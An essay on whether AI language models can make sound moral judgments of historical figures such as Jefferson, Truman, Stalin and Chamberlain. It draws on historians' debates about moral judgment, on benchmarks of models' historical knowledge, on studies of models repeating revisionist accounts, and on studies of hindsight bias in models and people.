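# Whether AI systems can judge historical figures morally, and what they must understand to do so

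## What it means to judge a historical figure morally

A moral judgment of a historical figure is a claim that someone in the past did right or wrong, was a good or bad person, or deserves blame or honor. Historians and preachers have long made such claims, and people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for them too. A user might ask "Was Truman wrong to bomb Hiroshima?" or "Was Jefferson a bad person?", and the answer often includes a verdict, such as "this was wrong" or "he is to blame". These chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Whether such a system can judge Truman or Jefferson well depends first on what judging them involves, and users' questions tend to combine several kinds of judgment.

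### What an answer can judge

Thomas Jefferson wrote the Declaration of Independence and held people as slaves. We can judge the act by asking whether the slaveholding was wrong. Blaming him for it goes further, because blame means holding a person at fault for a wrong, and coercion or honest ignorance may excuse someone who did a wrong thing. We can also ask whether he was a bad man, which is a judgment of his character, the settled traits that show in how someone behaves over a lifetime. Whether a city should keep his statue is a question about honour today, which the living decide for reasons of their own.

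Judgments about an act, a person's character and their blame can differ. American Heritage's *Should The Historian Make Moral Judgments?* (2026, though the text is decades older) calls slavery "an unmitigated evil" but denies that everyone who inherited it, lived by it or fought for it was an evil person. Its reason is that most of us would also have got used to slavery if we had grown up in that society. That seems right, but it does not support the essay's further claim that it is absurd to pass moral judgment on slaveholders at all. Even if a wrong act does not prove bad character, we can still ask whether a particular slaveholder, with his education and his choices, was at fault.

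People can also honour a historical figure without approving of everything he did. Annette Gordon-Reed, the historian of the Hemings family whom Jefferson enslaved, said in The Harvard Gazette's *Must We Allow Symbols of Racism on Public Land* that people raise monuments to him because of the Declaration and not to promote slavery. "The main duty is not to hide the bitter parts," she added. When a Jefferson statue was disputed, she objected to taking it down, the New York Times (2021) reported, though she thought the New-York Historical Society, of which she is a trustee, would be the best place for it if it had to move. Her view of the statue does not imply that she thinks lightly of his slaveholding.

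A person's character usually has to be judged on more than one scale. *History Will Judge* (Grigoriev, 2020) examines how the philosopher David Hume judged past people. It quotes his description of the prime minister Robert Walpole as a better man in private than in public, whose ministry did more for his family than for the country. Hume rates Walpole on several scales, and Grigoriev finds no settled way of converting one into another. Hume also did not infer a person's character from the results of their actions. He thought love of liberty was a virtue in Brutus even though it helped to bring down the Roman republic.

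Lord Acton, the Victorian historian of liberty, objected to separating the judgment of people's acts from the honour given to them. "The final judgment depends on the worst action," he wrote to his fellow historian Mandell Creighton in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887). John Calvin may have been one of the greatest religious writers, but Acton thought Geneva's burning of Servetus for heresy was enough to settle the reputation Calvin deserves. He also gave Creighton the case of Charles Borromeo, a papal minister who wrote to an Italian government that the Pope was growing impatient to hear that some exiles with a price on their heads had been killed. Rome made Borromeo a saint, and Acton thought that anyone who went on honouring him had in effect taken a view of the murder. Even if one disagrees with Acton, the example shows that anyone who wants to separate act from honour has to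 give a reason.

A chatbot that explains only why slavery was wrong has not answered the question "Was Jefferson a bad person?"

### When a judgment is sound

A moral judgment is sound if it is correct or defensible and the judge holds it for the reasons that support it. "Defensible" covers cases, perhaps including the bombing of Hiroshima, where well-informed people reason carefully and still disagree. The requirement about reasons excludes verdicts that the judge reached by luck or merely repeated from others.

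Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether Truman did wrong may get the right answer, but nobody would call that judging him. It is harder to notice when someone is only repeating the views around them, because the resulting verdicts are often respectable. *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)*, a post on the historian's blog ACOUP, gives the example of Johann Gustav Droysen and William Tarn, two upper-class men living in imperial monarchies who both thought Alexander the Great's imperial monarchy was splendid. They did not feel they had to state the values behind that opinion, because their readers shared them. American Heritage describes a similar case, in which Catholic historians defended the persecution of Protestants and Protestant historians viewed the persecution of Catholics calmly.

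A student today who condemns slavery only because everyone around her does is right, but the same method would have led her to defend slavery in Charleston in 1850. It also gives her no way to judge a practice that nobody has yet taught her to condemn or excuse. This matters for machines that have learned from what other people wrote, because repetition alone can produce a correct verdict on a much-discussed figure.

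Holding a verdict for good reasons requires three kinds of understanding. The first is historical knowledge of what the person did and how good the evidence for it is. The second is a grasp of the person's situation, meaning what they knew, feared and could have done instead. American Heritage quotes Creighton describing this as his own method: "I try to put myself in their place: to see their limitations". The third is moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong in a way that carries over to new cases. Someone could recite the casualty figures for Hiroshima and the date of every meeting that led up to the bombing, and still not see why it matters that most of the dead were civilians.

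Acton drew part of this division himself when he wrote to Creighton about Pope Sixtus IV, who authorised the Spanish Inquisition. Whether Sixtus was responsible, he wrote, "depends simply on the ordinary evidence of history", but whether he was infamous depends on what one thinks of persecution, which historical evidence cannot settle.

### Whether to judge at all

Many historians would say that judging historical figures morally is a mistake. In the 1840s William Hickling Prescott, the Boston historian of the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, declined to condemn the conquistadors. To judge them fairly, he wrote, "we must not do it by the lights of our own age". He was warning against what people now call presentism, reading the past through the knowledge and values of the present. Prescott also had a second reason, which is harder to defend today. He thought the destruction of the Aztec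 and Inca civilisations was necessary for progress. American Heritage observes that the two reasons are hard to reconcile. A writer who calls a conquest progress has already judged it by the standards of his own age. The preacher Theodore Parker attacked Prescott at length for excusing the conquerors' cruelties, arguing that a historian has a duty to judge events as well as recount them.

Acton took Parker's side of the question and pushed it further. He told his audience in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in 1895 "never to debase the moral currency", and he knew he was in the minority. His argument in that lecture is about where excuses lead. Once the historian takes account of the times, Acton said, and then of the class a man came from, his schoolmasters, his preachers and the movement he obeyed, responsibility spreads over so many people that "not a culprit is left for execution".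 In the letters he adds that those who hold power deserve less benefit of the doubt than other people, since no court will ever try them. (The line about absolute power corrupting absolutely comes from the same letter.)

This is a strong argument against excusing everybody, but a weaker one for judging everybody alike, because it depends on a factual claim. In his letter, Acton allows that date may have "some little value" as an excuse for people who could not have known right from wrong. He denies that this excuses anyone at the centre of Christendom in 1500 because, he says, Christian ethics had changed little since the apostles. If he was wrong about what such people could have known, much of his severity is unjustified.

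The French medievalist Marc Bloch objected to judging because he thought that people who do it habitually lose even the taste for explaining. If the verdict only came at the end, readers could skip it. In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, he wrote that scholars and judges both submit to the facts, but the scholar has finished once he has explained them, while the judge must also pass sentence, which requires a table of values that no science can supply. Bloch begged Robespierre's admirers and enemies to just tell us what Robespierre was. He also gave the example of the confiscated land sold during the French Revolution. The government sold it in small lots and without auctions, which cost the treasury dearly, and later scholars denounced the policy from a safe distance. Bloch thought they would have done better to ask what the revolutionaries wanted, which was to get land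 to poor peasants and keep them loyal.

Richard Evans, a historian at Cambridge, writes in *Our job is to explain* (2003), "The historian's job is to explain; it is for others to judge." He objects even to sorting the people of the Third Reich or the slave trade into "perpetrators", "victims" and "bystanders", because these categories come from morality and law. He accepts that people may judge the past, but denies that historians should do it for them as part of their work.

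The opposing view is that historians cannot keep judgment out of their writing, whatever they intend. American Heritage gives the usual argument that a writer's choice of subject, facts and vocabulary reveals a view, so the writer had better admit to one. Donald Bloxham has made the fullest recent case, in *History and Morality* (2020). According to Gilbert's review of the book, *The Same World for All of Us*, Bloxham treats historical context as one of the causes of what people did, and so argues that historians must hold past actors responsible instead of blaming their cultures. He concludes that historians cannot switch off their moral faculties and should not want to. Another reviewer, Woolf (2020), rightly separates the claim that historians cannot help judging from the claim that they should not try to hold back. The first does not establish the second, just as the fact that all writers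 make errors is no reason to stop correcting them.

On the first proposition, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bloch accepts that a general who deliberately leads his troops to defeat has betrayed them, because that is the word for what he did, and thinks it pedantic to avoid it. Evans told the newspaper Dawn that a historian "cannot avoid expressing certain values", although he thought it unnecessary or simplistic to call someone good or bad. The two camps still disagree about how far a writer should go beyond plain description.

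Jay (2025), in *Can History Absolve?*, argues against some people's hope that "history" will eventually judge historical figures for us. If history means the course of events, its verdict is victors' justice, which treats winning as proof that the winner was the better party. If it means the people who write about the past, their accounts rarely agree, and their judgment is as fallible as anyone's. Grigoriev adds that later observers gain access to secret papers and some distance from the quarrel, but lose things that contemporaries knew. A language model's answer blends the opinions of many writers, with popular opinions counting for more, so it shouldn't be taken for the judgment of history either.

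### What this means for a machine that only describes

The dispute among historians suggests that a user or developer can only partly avoid moral judgment by asking a chatbot for just the facts. Woolf says that historians have an inescapable moral sensitivity "simply by being human beings and not bots". A bot may well have no such sensitivity, but the point about vocabulary still applies to it. A summary of Cortés in Mexico has to use some word for the killing, and "massacre", "battle" and "pacification" each imply something different about whether it was wrong. The system also has to choose which facts to include in four paragraphs. So even a bare description requires some of the understanding that a verdict needs, at least enough to tell when "betrayed" or "murdered" is accurate.

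An AI system can call a massacre a massacre without saying how far Cortés was to blame, what sort of man he was, or whether his monuments should stay. It can also make what American Heritage calls a professional judgment, such as that Lee was correct to surrender at Appomattox, without making a moral one. Whether it should stop there depends on what the person wanted. ACOUP reports from experience that most people who ask a historian about a figure want to know what they should think. It advises historians to set out the facts first, then the judgment, and to state which standard the judgment uses. That advice applies to AI systems too. Evans leaves judgment to "others", who presumably include the person asking the question.

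### How a language model comes to a verdict

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text that includes histories, sermons, textbooks and arguments on internet forums. After each attempt, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The model can then continue a sentence about Truman as people usually do, with the familiar arguments for and against dropping the atomic bomb. In post-training, developers train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers to shape how it behaves towards users. This stage strongly influences whether it gives a verdict, hedges or declines. The user's prompt matters too, since "Was Truman a war criminal?" and "Why did Truman have no choice?" make different continuations likely. Many current models also write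 out some reasoning before they answer. Each new word depends on the words already there, so that reasoning can change the verdict, though it may not accurately describe what produced it. No stage of this process directly checks that a verdict rests on the reasons that support it. Training favours words that people would probably write or that raters approve of, and a model might come to produce those words by learning the moral considerations behind them or by learning only the patterns in the wording.

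## Knowing what the person did

To judge whether an act was wrong, people have to know what the act was, and a bare record of it may not be enough. In Virginia before the Civil War, some free Black men legally owned their wives. An 1806 state law required newly freed people to leave Virginia within a year, so a man who had bought his wife from her owner might keep her as his legal property to let her stay with him. Someone who condemns him as a slaveholder has misunderstood what he did, even if everything they believe about slavery is correct.

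There can be a lot to know even about a simple act. In 1936 Johann Nelböck murdered the philosopher Moritz Schlick, his former teacher, in Vienna. Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, review the evidence. Nelböck had hated Schlick for years, believed he was having an affair with a woman Nelböck was attracted to, and had spent time in a psychiatric clinic with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. At his trial he said he had killed Schlick for promoting "a treacherous Jewish philosophy". This was probably a bid for leniency, but to understand that, one has to know that Austria was then under an authoritarian regime whose judge might be sympathetic to such a motive. Nelböck escaped the usual death sentence.

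Historians still dispute how far politics drove Nelböck to kill Schlick. The philosopher Eckehart Köhler argued in 1968, from interviews with witnesses, that Schlick's political opponents had exploited Nelböck's mental instability to push him towards murder. How much we blame Nelböck, and whether we blame anyone else, depends partly on whether Köhler was right. So a language model that judges Nelböck needs to get the killer and the date right, understand what his courtroom speech meant in 1936, and tell the user that his motive is disputed.

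### Tests of historical knowledge

Language models did poorly on a test of historical knowledge in 2024. In *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues tested seven models that August with questions from Seshat, a databank of what scholars know about past societies. The test drew on about 36,000 data points covering some 600 societies, mostly from before the Industrial Revolution. Each question had four possible answers, covering whether something, such as writing, was present or absent in a society and whether scholars have direct evidence for this or only infer it.

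The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 46.0% (GPT-4-Turbo), where guessing would give 25%. Balanced accuracy averages the scores for the four answers, so a model can't beat guessing by always picking the most common one. When the researchers counted only the "present" and "absent" categories, the range was 57.6% to 63.2%, against 50% for guessing, so telling evidence from inference was not the models' only difficulty.

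Many of the questions concerned law, religion and discrimination, which a judge needs to know about to understand what an act meant. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 55.3% for 8000 to 6000 BCE to 38.7% for the period after 1500 CE, when most of the people users ask about lived. The stronger models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. Hauser and colleagues concluded that the models fell short of experts, but they did not give historians the same questions, so nobody knows what an expert would have scored. The test is also out of date as a guide to current systems. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for it, *HiST-LLM*, lists only seven models, with GPT-4-Turbo near the top.

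Newer models do very well on school history exams. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the human average was 44.1%. The exams and their official answers were online, so some may have been in the models' training data. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that current models lack ordinary textbook knowledge.

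AI systems do much worse on specialist history. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had historians write 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for some 1,300 years. The historians also wrote a rubric for each question, listing the points a good answer should contain, about 27 on average. On the questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, the best of 18 models, Qwen3-235B, scored 28.1 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored just under 27, and GPT-5.2 scored 14.1 with its reasoning mode on.

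The leading models triggered few of the rubric's penalties for errors, so they seem to have lost most of their marks by leaving things out. A score of 28 therefore does not mean that 72% of the answer was false. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped less than one might expect, raising GPT-5.2's score by three points and leaving those of Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 unchanged. The review *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on history, and these three comparisons are only a small start.

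In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five history tests to find out why their results differ so much. He reports that models perform far worse on new questions than on ones they may have seen in training, on global history than on Western history, and on open answers than on multiple choice. A user will therefore probably get a more reliable answer about Jefferson than about a provincial official of the Qing dynasty.

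### Weighing sources and explaining events

The Polish examination also exposed a weakness, despite the models' high marks. One question from 2024 required candidates to put sources in chronological order. Six of the eight models got it wrong in every run because they compared what the sources described and ignored who had written them and in what circumstances. Trzoss and colleagues call this "source decontextualization", which means treating a document as plain information about the world. A model that read Nelböck's courtroom speech this way would take it as a straightforward report of his motive. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 avoided the mistake, so it may become rarer as models improve.

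Gao and colleagues found that models also struggled to reconcile conflicting records or scholarly views. Most models earned between 2% and 12% of the rubric points that required this, and none earned more than 23%. Most also failed to notice when a term had changed its meaning from one period to another. That is a serious weakness in a moral judge, because a word such as "servant" or "treason" may mean quite different things in different centuries.

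Jahrmann and colleagues complain more broadly that models check facts without interpreting them. For an art installation in Vienna, they had five models run a game in which visitors travelled back to 1936 to find out why Schlick was murdered. They then gave other models a transcript of a game run by ChatGPT and asked how accurate it was. ChatGPT had stressed right-wing ideology. Grok's reply disputed this, describing Nelböck's motives as "personal and psychological, not directly political", and the reply from Mistral's model raised similar doubts. Neither reply considered whether a diagnosis of schizophrenia from 1931 would be accepted today, or how years of antisemitic agitation at the university might have affected a man like Nelböck.

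The complaint is fair about those answers, but it is weak evidence about what models can do. Jahrmann and colleagues asked for a check of historical accuracy and got one. ChatGPT also offered an interpretation of the murder, though it gave no argument for it. The example is still useful because Grok confidently answered a question that historians have left open, and Nelböck's blame depends on the answer.

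### Accounts that leave out the worst

Governments and political movements have often spread false accounts of what they did, and language models learn from text that contains those accounts. *Preserving Historical Truth* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models repeat such accounts. The researchers collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. For each event they wrote a factual summary and a revisionist one, which here means a documented distortion that serves a political purpose. They turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a newspaper article, a museum label, a commemorative speech and a fact-check.

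Five small or mid-sized models answered the requests: GPT-4.1-mini, Grok-3-mini, Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral-7B. Three other language models graded the answers, first deciding by majority whether each one matched the factual summary. They then scored the failed answers from 1 to 4. A score of 1 meant that the answer presented the revisionist story as true, 2 that it softened or omitted the worst facts, 3 that it treated the two accounts as equally valid, and 4 that it stated the core facts with some hedging or minor errors.

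When the requests were neutral, between 10.6% (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6% (Mistral-7B) of answers failed. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of the failures were outright falsehoods, which scored 1. Omission was much more common and accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures. Ortu and colleagues give the example of an answer that describes a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". That phrase may be true, but a reader who relied on it would not know that there was a crime to judge.

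The form of the request mattered too. Models failed most often on social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and least often on fact-checks, structured records and textbook chapters. Some of this may come from the scoring, since a model asked for both sides of a debate could fail for giving both without saying which was right. But the formats themselves may also contribute, since an 80-word museum label has little room for detail and a commemorative speech is expected to praise its subject.

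Ortu and colleagues then wrote requests that pushed the revisionist account, for instance by asking the model to defend a country against "false accusations". The failure rate rose to between 80.7% (GPT-4.1-mini) and 96.9% (Mistral-7B). This does not show that the models were persuaded, and a user who asks for a one-sided speech may know that it is one-sided. The danger is to someone who believes the accusations are false, because the model will usually write as if they were.

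Larger and newer models may share some of this tendency. On essay topics in the Polish examination that called for an argument against the stated thesis, GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in 66.7% of runs. Under the examiners' marking scheme, essays on the wrong side still averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for the others.

The exact percentages in the revisionism study deserve caution. No professional historian helped to write the summaries or grade the answers. The graders' majority verdict matched that of five graduate students on 86.2% of a sample of only 30 answers, but individual graders differed widely. One failed 8.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another failed 28.2%. Seven countries supply 84% of the events, and the highest failure rate, Iran's, comes from a single event. Models failed on 38.4% of answers about Guinea and 11.4% of those about Germany,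 a contrast that is better supported because it draws on 50 events for Guinea and 75 for Germany. It fits the idea that models do worse where there is less good material in English to learn from.

### From a false premise to a changed verdict

Ortu and colleagues graded accounts of events and did not ask for moral verdicts, but an account of what someone did can easily influence the verdict on them. One of their cases is the Soviet Union's antisemitic campaigns between 1948 and 1953. The revisionist summary repeats the Soviet government's claim that a group of doctors, several of them Jews working for American, British and Zionist interests, had conspired to murder senior officials. There was no such plot, as the Soviet government admitted soon after Stalin died.

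Suppose a user asks whether Stalin was wrong to have the doctors arrested, and the model accepts the government's claim that they were plotting murder. The only question left is then whether the police treated the suspects too harshly. The model might reason well about that, saying that a state may arrest people it suspects of murder but may not torture them, and conclude that Stalin was right to order the arrests but wrong in his methods. That verdict misses the main wrong, which was persecuting innocent people for an invented crime. Better moral principles would not correct it, because the model is mistaken about what happened.

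An account can have a similar effect even if every sentence in it is true. "The authorities arrested several doctors after the deaths of senior officials" is true, but it leaves out the invented charges and the antisemitism, so a reader would probably judge Stalin more gently.

Sometimes the description of the act itself is distorted. The study's factual summary of the 1979 war between China and Vietnam describes a large-scale Chinese ground offensive across the border. Official Chinese accounts called it a "self-defensive counterattack". Both accounts could give the same dates and troop movements, but "self-defensive" already contains most of a moral defence. To assess that word, a model would have to examine what Vietnam had done and whether it justified an invasion.

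The chance of a factual error can grow with the number of facts a verdict depends on. Suppose, for illustration, that a verdict depends on five facts, that a model gets each one right 80% of the time, and that its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it gets all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

In practice the errors would be correlated. A model that relies on the Soviet story about the doctors will probably be wrong about the plot, the evidence and Stalin's motive, while one that relies on a sound account of the case will be right about all three. This raises the chance of getting everything right above 33%, though it can never exceed the 80% chance of getting any one fact right. It also makes the errors harder to spot, because the false claims support one another and form a coherent story. Some factual errors, such as giving the wrong month for the arrests, should not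 change the model's verdict on Stalin.

### Whether search and source-reading tools solve the problem

However, a chatbot no longer has to rely on memory, since it can search the web or read documents that the user supplies. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, made this point in defence of a historian's experiments with them. The historian had given the models original sources to work on, but critics wrongly assumed that he was asking the models to recall facts. Poor scores on a test like HiST-LLM are weak evidence of how well models do that kind of work.

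Current models are good at reading old documents. RISE, a research-support unit at the University of Basel, publishes results for humanities tasks. On one task that uses pages from eighteenth-century newspapers, the best models score between 98 and 99 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98.6 in one run and 96.5 in another. If a user uploads one of Jefferson's letters, a current model will probably read it correctly.

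Finding the right documents is harder. Gao and colleagues tested retrieval, in which a search system finds passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The commercial models averaged 20.2 with retrieval, but 23.1 when the prompt told them to act as historians. A few models benefited from retrieval, including OpenAI's o3, which scored 20.3 with it and 17.1 in the historian's role. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower average to a shortage of good ancient Chinese material in the searched collections, which meant that the system often returned irrelevant fragments. That problem should be much smaller for Truman, whose decisions are extensively documented.

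The benefit of reference books also depends on the expertise of whoever uses them. Gao and colleagues gave the same kinds of questions to about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The leading models were competitive on historical reasoning, but fell far behind the historians who could consult references at explaining terms and establishing facts. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, which introduces a test of 414 reviewed questions, likewise argues that general-purpose agents, meaning models that can use tools such as search, lack the expertise for complex historical questions.

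Search should therefore help most with names, dates and numbers, and with events that historians have covered well. It helps less when the sources are misleading. A user who asks for evidence of the doctors' plot may well get the Soviet government's original announcement of it. The announcement is a genuine document with a correct date, but the model still has to work out that the people who issued it were lying.

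## Seeing the decision as the person saw it

A judge who has every fact right can still be unfair to a historical figure by reading the record with the ending in mind. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, is the usual example. In September 1938 Hitler was threatening to invade Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region with about three million German speakers. Chamberlain flew to Germany three times, and at Munich he and the leaders of France and Italy agreed to let Hitler have the region. The Czechoslovak government had no seat at the conference. Six months later German troops occupied Prague, and within a year of Munich Britain was at war. Almost everyone who asks whether Chamberlain was wrong knows about Prague and the war, which he did not know about when he made the agreement.

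Seeing the Munich agreement as Chamberlain saw it means starting with what he believed. He thought Hitler wanted to bring Germans into Germany and might then stop. After their first meeting he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He was mistaken, but signing the agreement in that belief was a different act from signing it while expecting Hitler to take Prague.

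We also need to know which options Chamberlain could see. He could have promised to fight alongside France, or sought an alliance with the Soviet Union, which he distrusted. In August Ewald von Kleist, an emissary of Hitler's conservative opponents, came to London to urge Britain to stand firm, and suggested that German generals might then turn on Hitler. Chamberlain discounted this, comparing Kleist to the Jacobite exiles who had plotted at the French court against William III. Historians now know that some German officers were plotting, so encouraging them looks like a more serious option to us than it did to him.

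The foreseeable risks are those that a careful person in Chamberlain's position could have recognised, whether or not he did. His military advisers had warned that Britain could not stop Germany overrunning Czechoslovakia. Official planners feared that bombing might kill 600,000 people in Britain in the first two months of a war. A reader who knows that bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war may not take that fear seriously enough. But some people at the time saw the danger that Chamberlain missed. Within a week of Munich, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that Czechoslovakia would lose its independence, perhaps in a matter of months. His speech is good evidence that the danger was foreseeable because he gave it before the event.

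Finally, he was under pressure to avoid war. The French government did not want to fight, several Dominions were reluctant to join a war over Czechoslovakia, and millions of voters remembered the First World War. These pressures don't make the agreement right, but a judge who ignores them will underestimate the consequences of refusing it.

### Collingwood on re-enacting past thought

The philosopher R. G. Collingwood's posthumous book *The Idea of History* (1946) gives the best-known account of how a historian recovers a decision. Collingwood distinguished the outside of an event from its inside. When Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the outside was a man and his army going over a river, and the inside was the thought that the crossing expressed, including Caesar's defiance of the Republic's law. Collingwood held that historians understand an action by re-enacting this thought, which means thinking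 it again for themselves.

His example is a historian who reads an edict issued by a Roman emperor. Besides translating the words, she has to see the situation the emperor was trying to deal with as he saw it, consider the possible ways of dealing with it, and work out the reasons for choosing one of them, as if the problem were her own. For Munich, this means starting with French reluctance, the forecasts about bombing and Hitler's assurances, and reasoning forward to the agreement without using anything that happened in 1939. The method suits deliberate decisions like this one better than panic or habit, where there may be little reasoning to re-enact.

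One objection is that a later mind cannot see the decision as the person saw it. The historian cannot forget what she knows about Prague, and she thinks in concepts that took shape afterwards. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer and others that historical understanding comes from a "fusion of horizons" rather than from recovering an uncontaminated past. In this fusion, the past and present worlds meet and the historian reflects on how they differ.

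Collingwood answered that two people can think the same thought even if the rest of their thinking is quite different. Someone who follows one of Euclid's proofs today thinks what Euclid thought. He also said that a historian who re-enacts a past thought keeps her own knowledge and criticises the thought as she goes. The past thought remains part of her present thinking, which stops her from mistaking it for her own view.

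This seems right about proofs, but less so about politics. We can hardly consider the sentence "Hitler can be relied upon" as Chamberlain did, because the name now means something it could not have meant to him. But this objection shows only that re-enactment is incomplete. A historian who has worked through the bombing forecasts still understands the decision better than one who hasn't. Re-enacting a decision also doesn't commit anyone to approving of it. Collingwood himself attacked the government's abandonment of Czechoslovakia in his 1939 autobiography.

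### How the outcome changes the judgment

Knowing how a decision turned out can distort our judgment of it in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by the information available when the person made it. Hindsight bias is well established. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, an article on medical training, cites a review that found over 800 publications on it, and psychologists have observed it across age groups and cultures.

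Suppose a hundred leaders faced the same choice with the same information, and all took an option with a foreseeable 10% chance of disaster. About ten of them would meet with disaster. But all hundred took the same risk, so either all of them were reckless or none were. A judge with hindsight bias looks at one of the ten and decides that the chance must have been more like 50%. A judge with outcome bias accepts that it was 10%, but still thinks the unlucky leader decided badly. Whether a 10% risk was worth taking depends on the alternatives. If every other option had a 30% chance of the same disaster, the leaders chose well.

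An experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, shows how this works in ordinary people. They gave 169 Americans a story about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. She decides that it won't flood this year and spends the flood-protection money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

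People who read about the flood thought it had been more probable, and they rated Ms Russel as more negligent and more to blame. The deaths seemed to increase blame by making people think she had had less reason to expect a dry year, and so had been negligent. Once the researchers allowed for these judgments of probability and negligence, the outcome had no significant direct effect on blame. But such judgments explained only about a third of the effect on punishment. People seem to want more punishment when someone has died, even apart from what they think the farmer should have known.

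Kneer and Skoczeń call the shift in probability a bias partly because it is much smaller when the same person reads both endings. Someone who sees the two versions side by side can tell that Ms Russel made the same decision in each.

But changing one's mind after a disaster is sometimes reasonable. Nobes et al. (2023) also found that people blame an agent more after a bad outcome mainly because they think the agent was more negligent, and they ask whether this is hindsight bias or a more rational updating. The philosopher Brian Hedden defended hindsight in his 2019 paper *Hindsight bias is not a bias*.

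A small calculation shows why updating can be reasonable. Suppose a historian thinks the risk a leader took was equally likely to be 10% or 50%, so her average estimate is 30%. She then learns that the disaster happened, which was five times as likely if the risk was 50%. She should now think there is a five in six chance that the risk was 50%, which raises her average estimate to about 43%. But if she already had good evidence that the risk was 10%, one disaster should hardly change her estimate. Either way, she should not conclude that the disaster was bound to happen. So the occupation of Prague is some evidence that there were warning signs in 1938, but what people wrote in 1938 is better evidence.

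Kneer and Skoczeń also tried to reduce the bias. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the ending helped somewhat, as did asking them to think about other ways the story could have ended. Having an expert tell them the actual probability worked best. No expert can supply that number for Munich, so the nearest substitute is to read the forecasts people made at the time, including those that proved wrong.

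### Hindsight in language models

Older language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave the farmer's story to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro, 100 times each. Each model first estimated the risk of a flood, then was told the ending and answered the same questions people had answered. The model could have repeated its earlier estimate, which was still in the conversation.

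In GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2, the flood raised all six ratings, from the probability of the flood to the punishment Ms Russel deserved. Effect sizes ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, whereas the largest in people was 0.83. Gemini Pro's ratings shifted only on the two probability questions, but it gave just 28 usable answers.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the models' answers varied only about half as much as people's. An effect size is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by how much the answers vary within each group, so halving the variation doubles the effect size even if the gap stays the same. This could explain the smallest effects in the models, but hardly one of 5.97. The models also date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

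Recent evidence comes from a different kind of task. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 models on 256 invented office jobs, such as sending invoices. Each job offered two tools, one of which had a clearly better record. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and picked a tool for the next run. It could also see the tools' full records, which showed that the earlier choice had been sound.

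After reading a lesson from an unlucky failure, the models picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent of one another. Without that statement, it might be reasonable to take a failure as a sign that the tool had just developed a fault. Six models showed a clear effect, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effect was small or absent in the five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

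The models treated a sound decision as a bad one because it failed, which is the mistake that hindsight encourages. They were choosing a tool, which is not the same as blaming a prime minister. Nakayashiki also told the model to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome, which reduced the share of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. A user who asks about Munich could add the same instruction, though this result suggests it would only partly work.

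In both experiments the researchers decided when the model learned the outcome. They could not do that with Munich, because the outcome is already in the model's training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives an example from finance. The training text contains both the news that a company has announced a loan and later articles about how its share price jumped, so the model learns the announcement together with its result. *HindsightBench* (2026), a protocol for auditing models on decisions with a date attached, calls this "parametric hindsight" because the knowledge is in the model's parameters, its internal numbers.

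### Why modern models tend towards presentism

Most writing about the Munich Agreement dates from after 1939, and a model learns from all of it. In 1938 "appeasement" was a respectable word that Chamberlain used for his own policy, but later writers nearly always use it as an accusation. When a model produces "Chamberlain's policy of appeasement", the words most likely to follow come from people who knew how the policy ended. Post-training also adds present-day values, because living people guide it.

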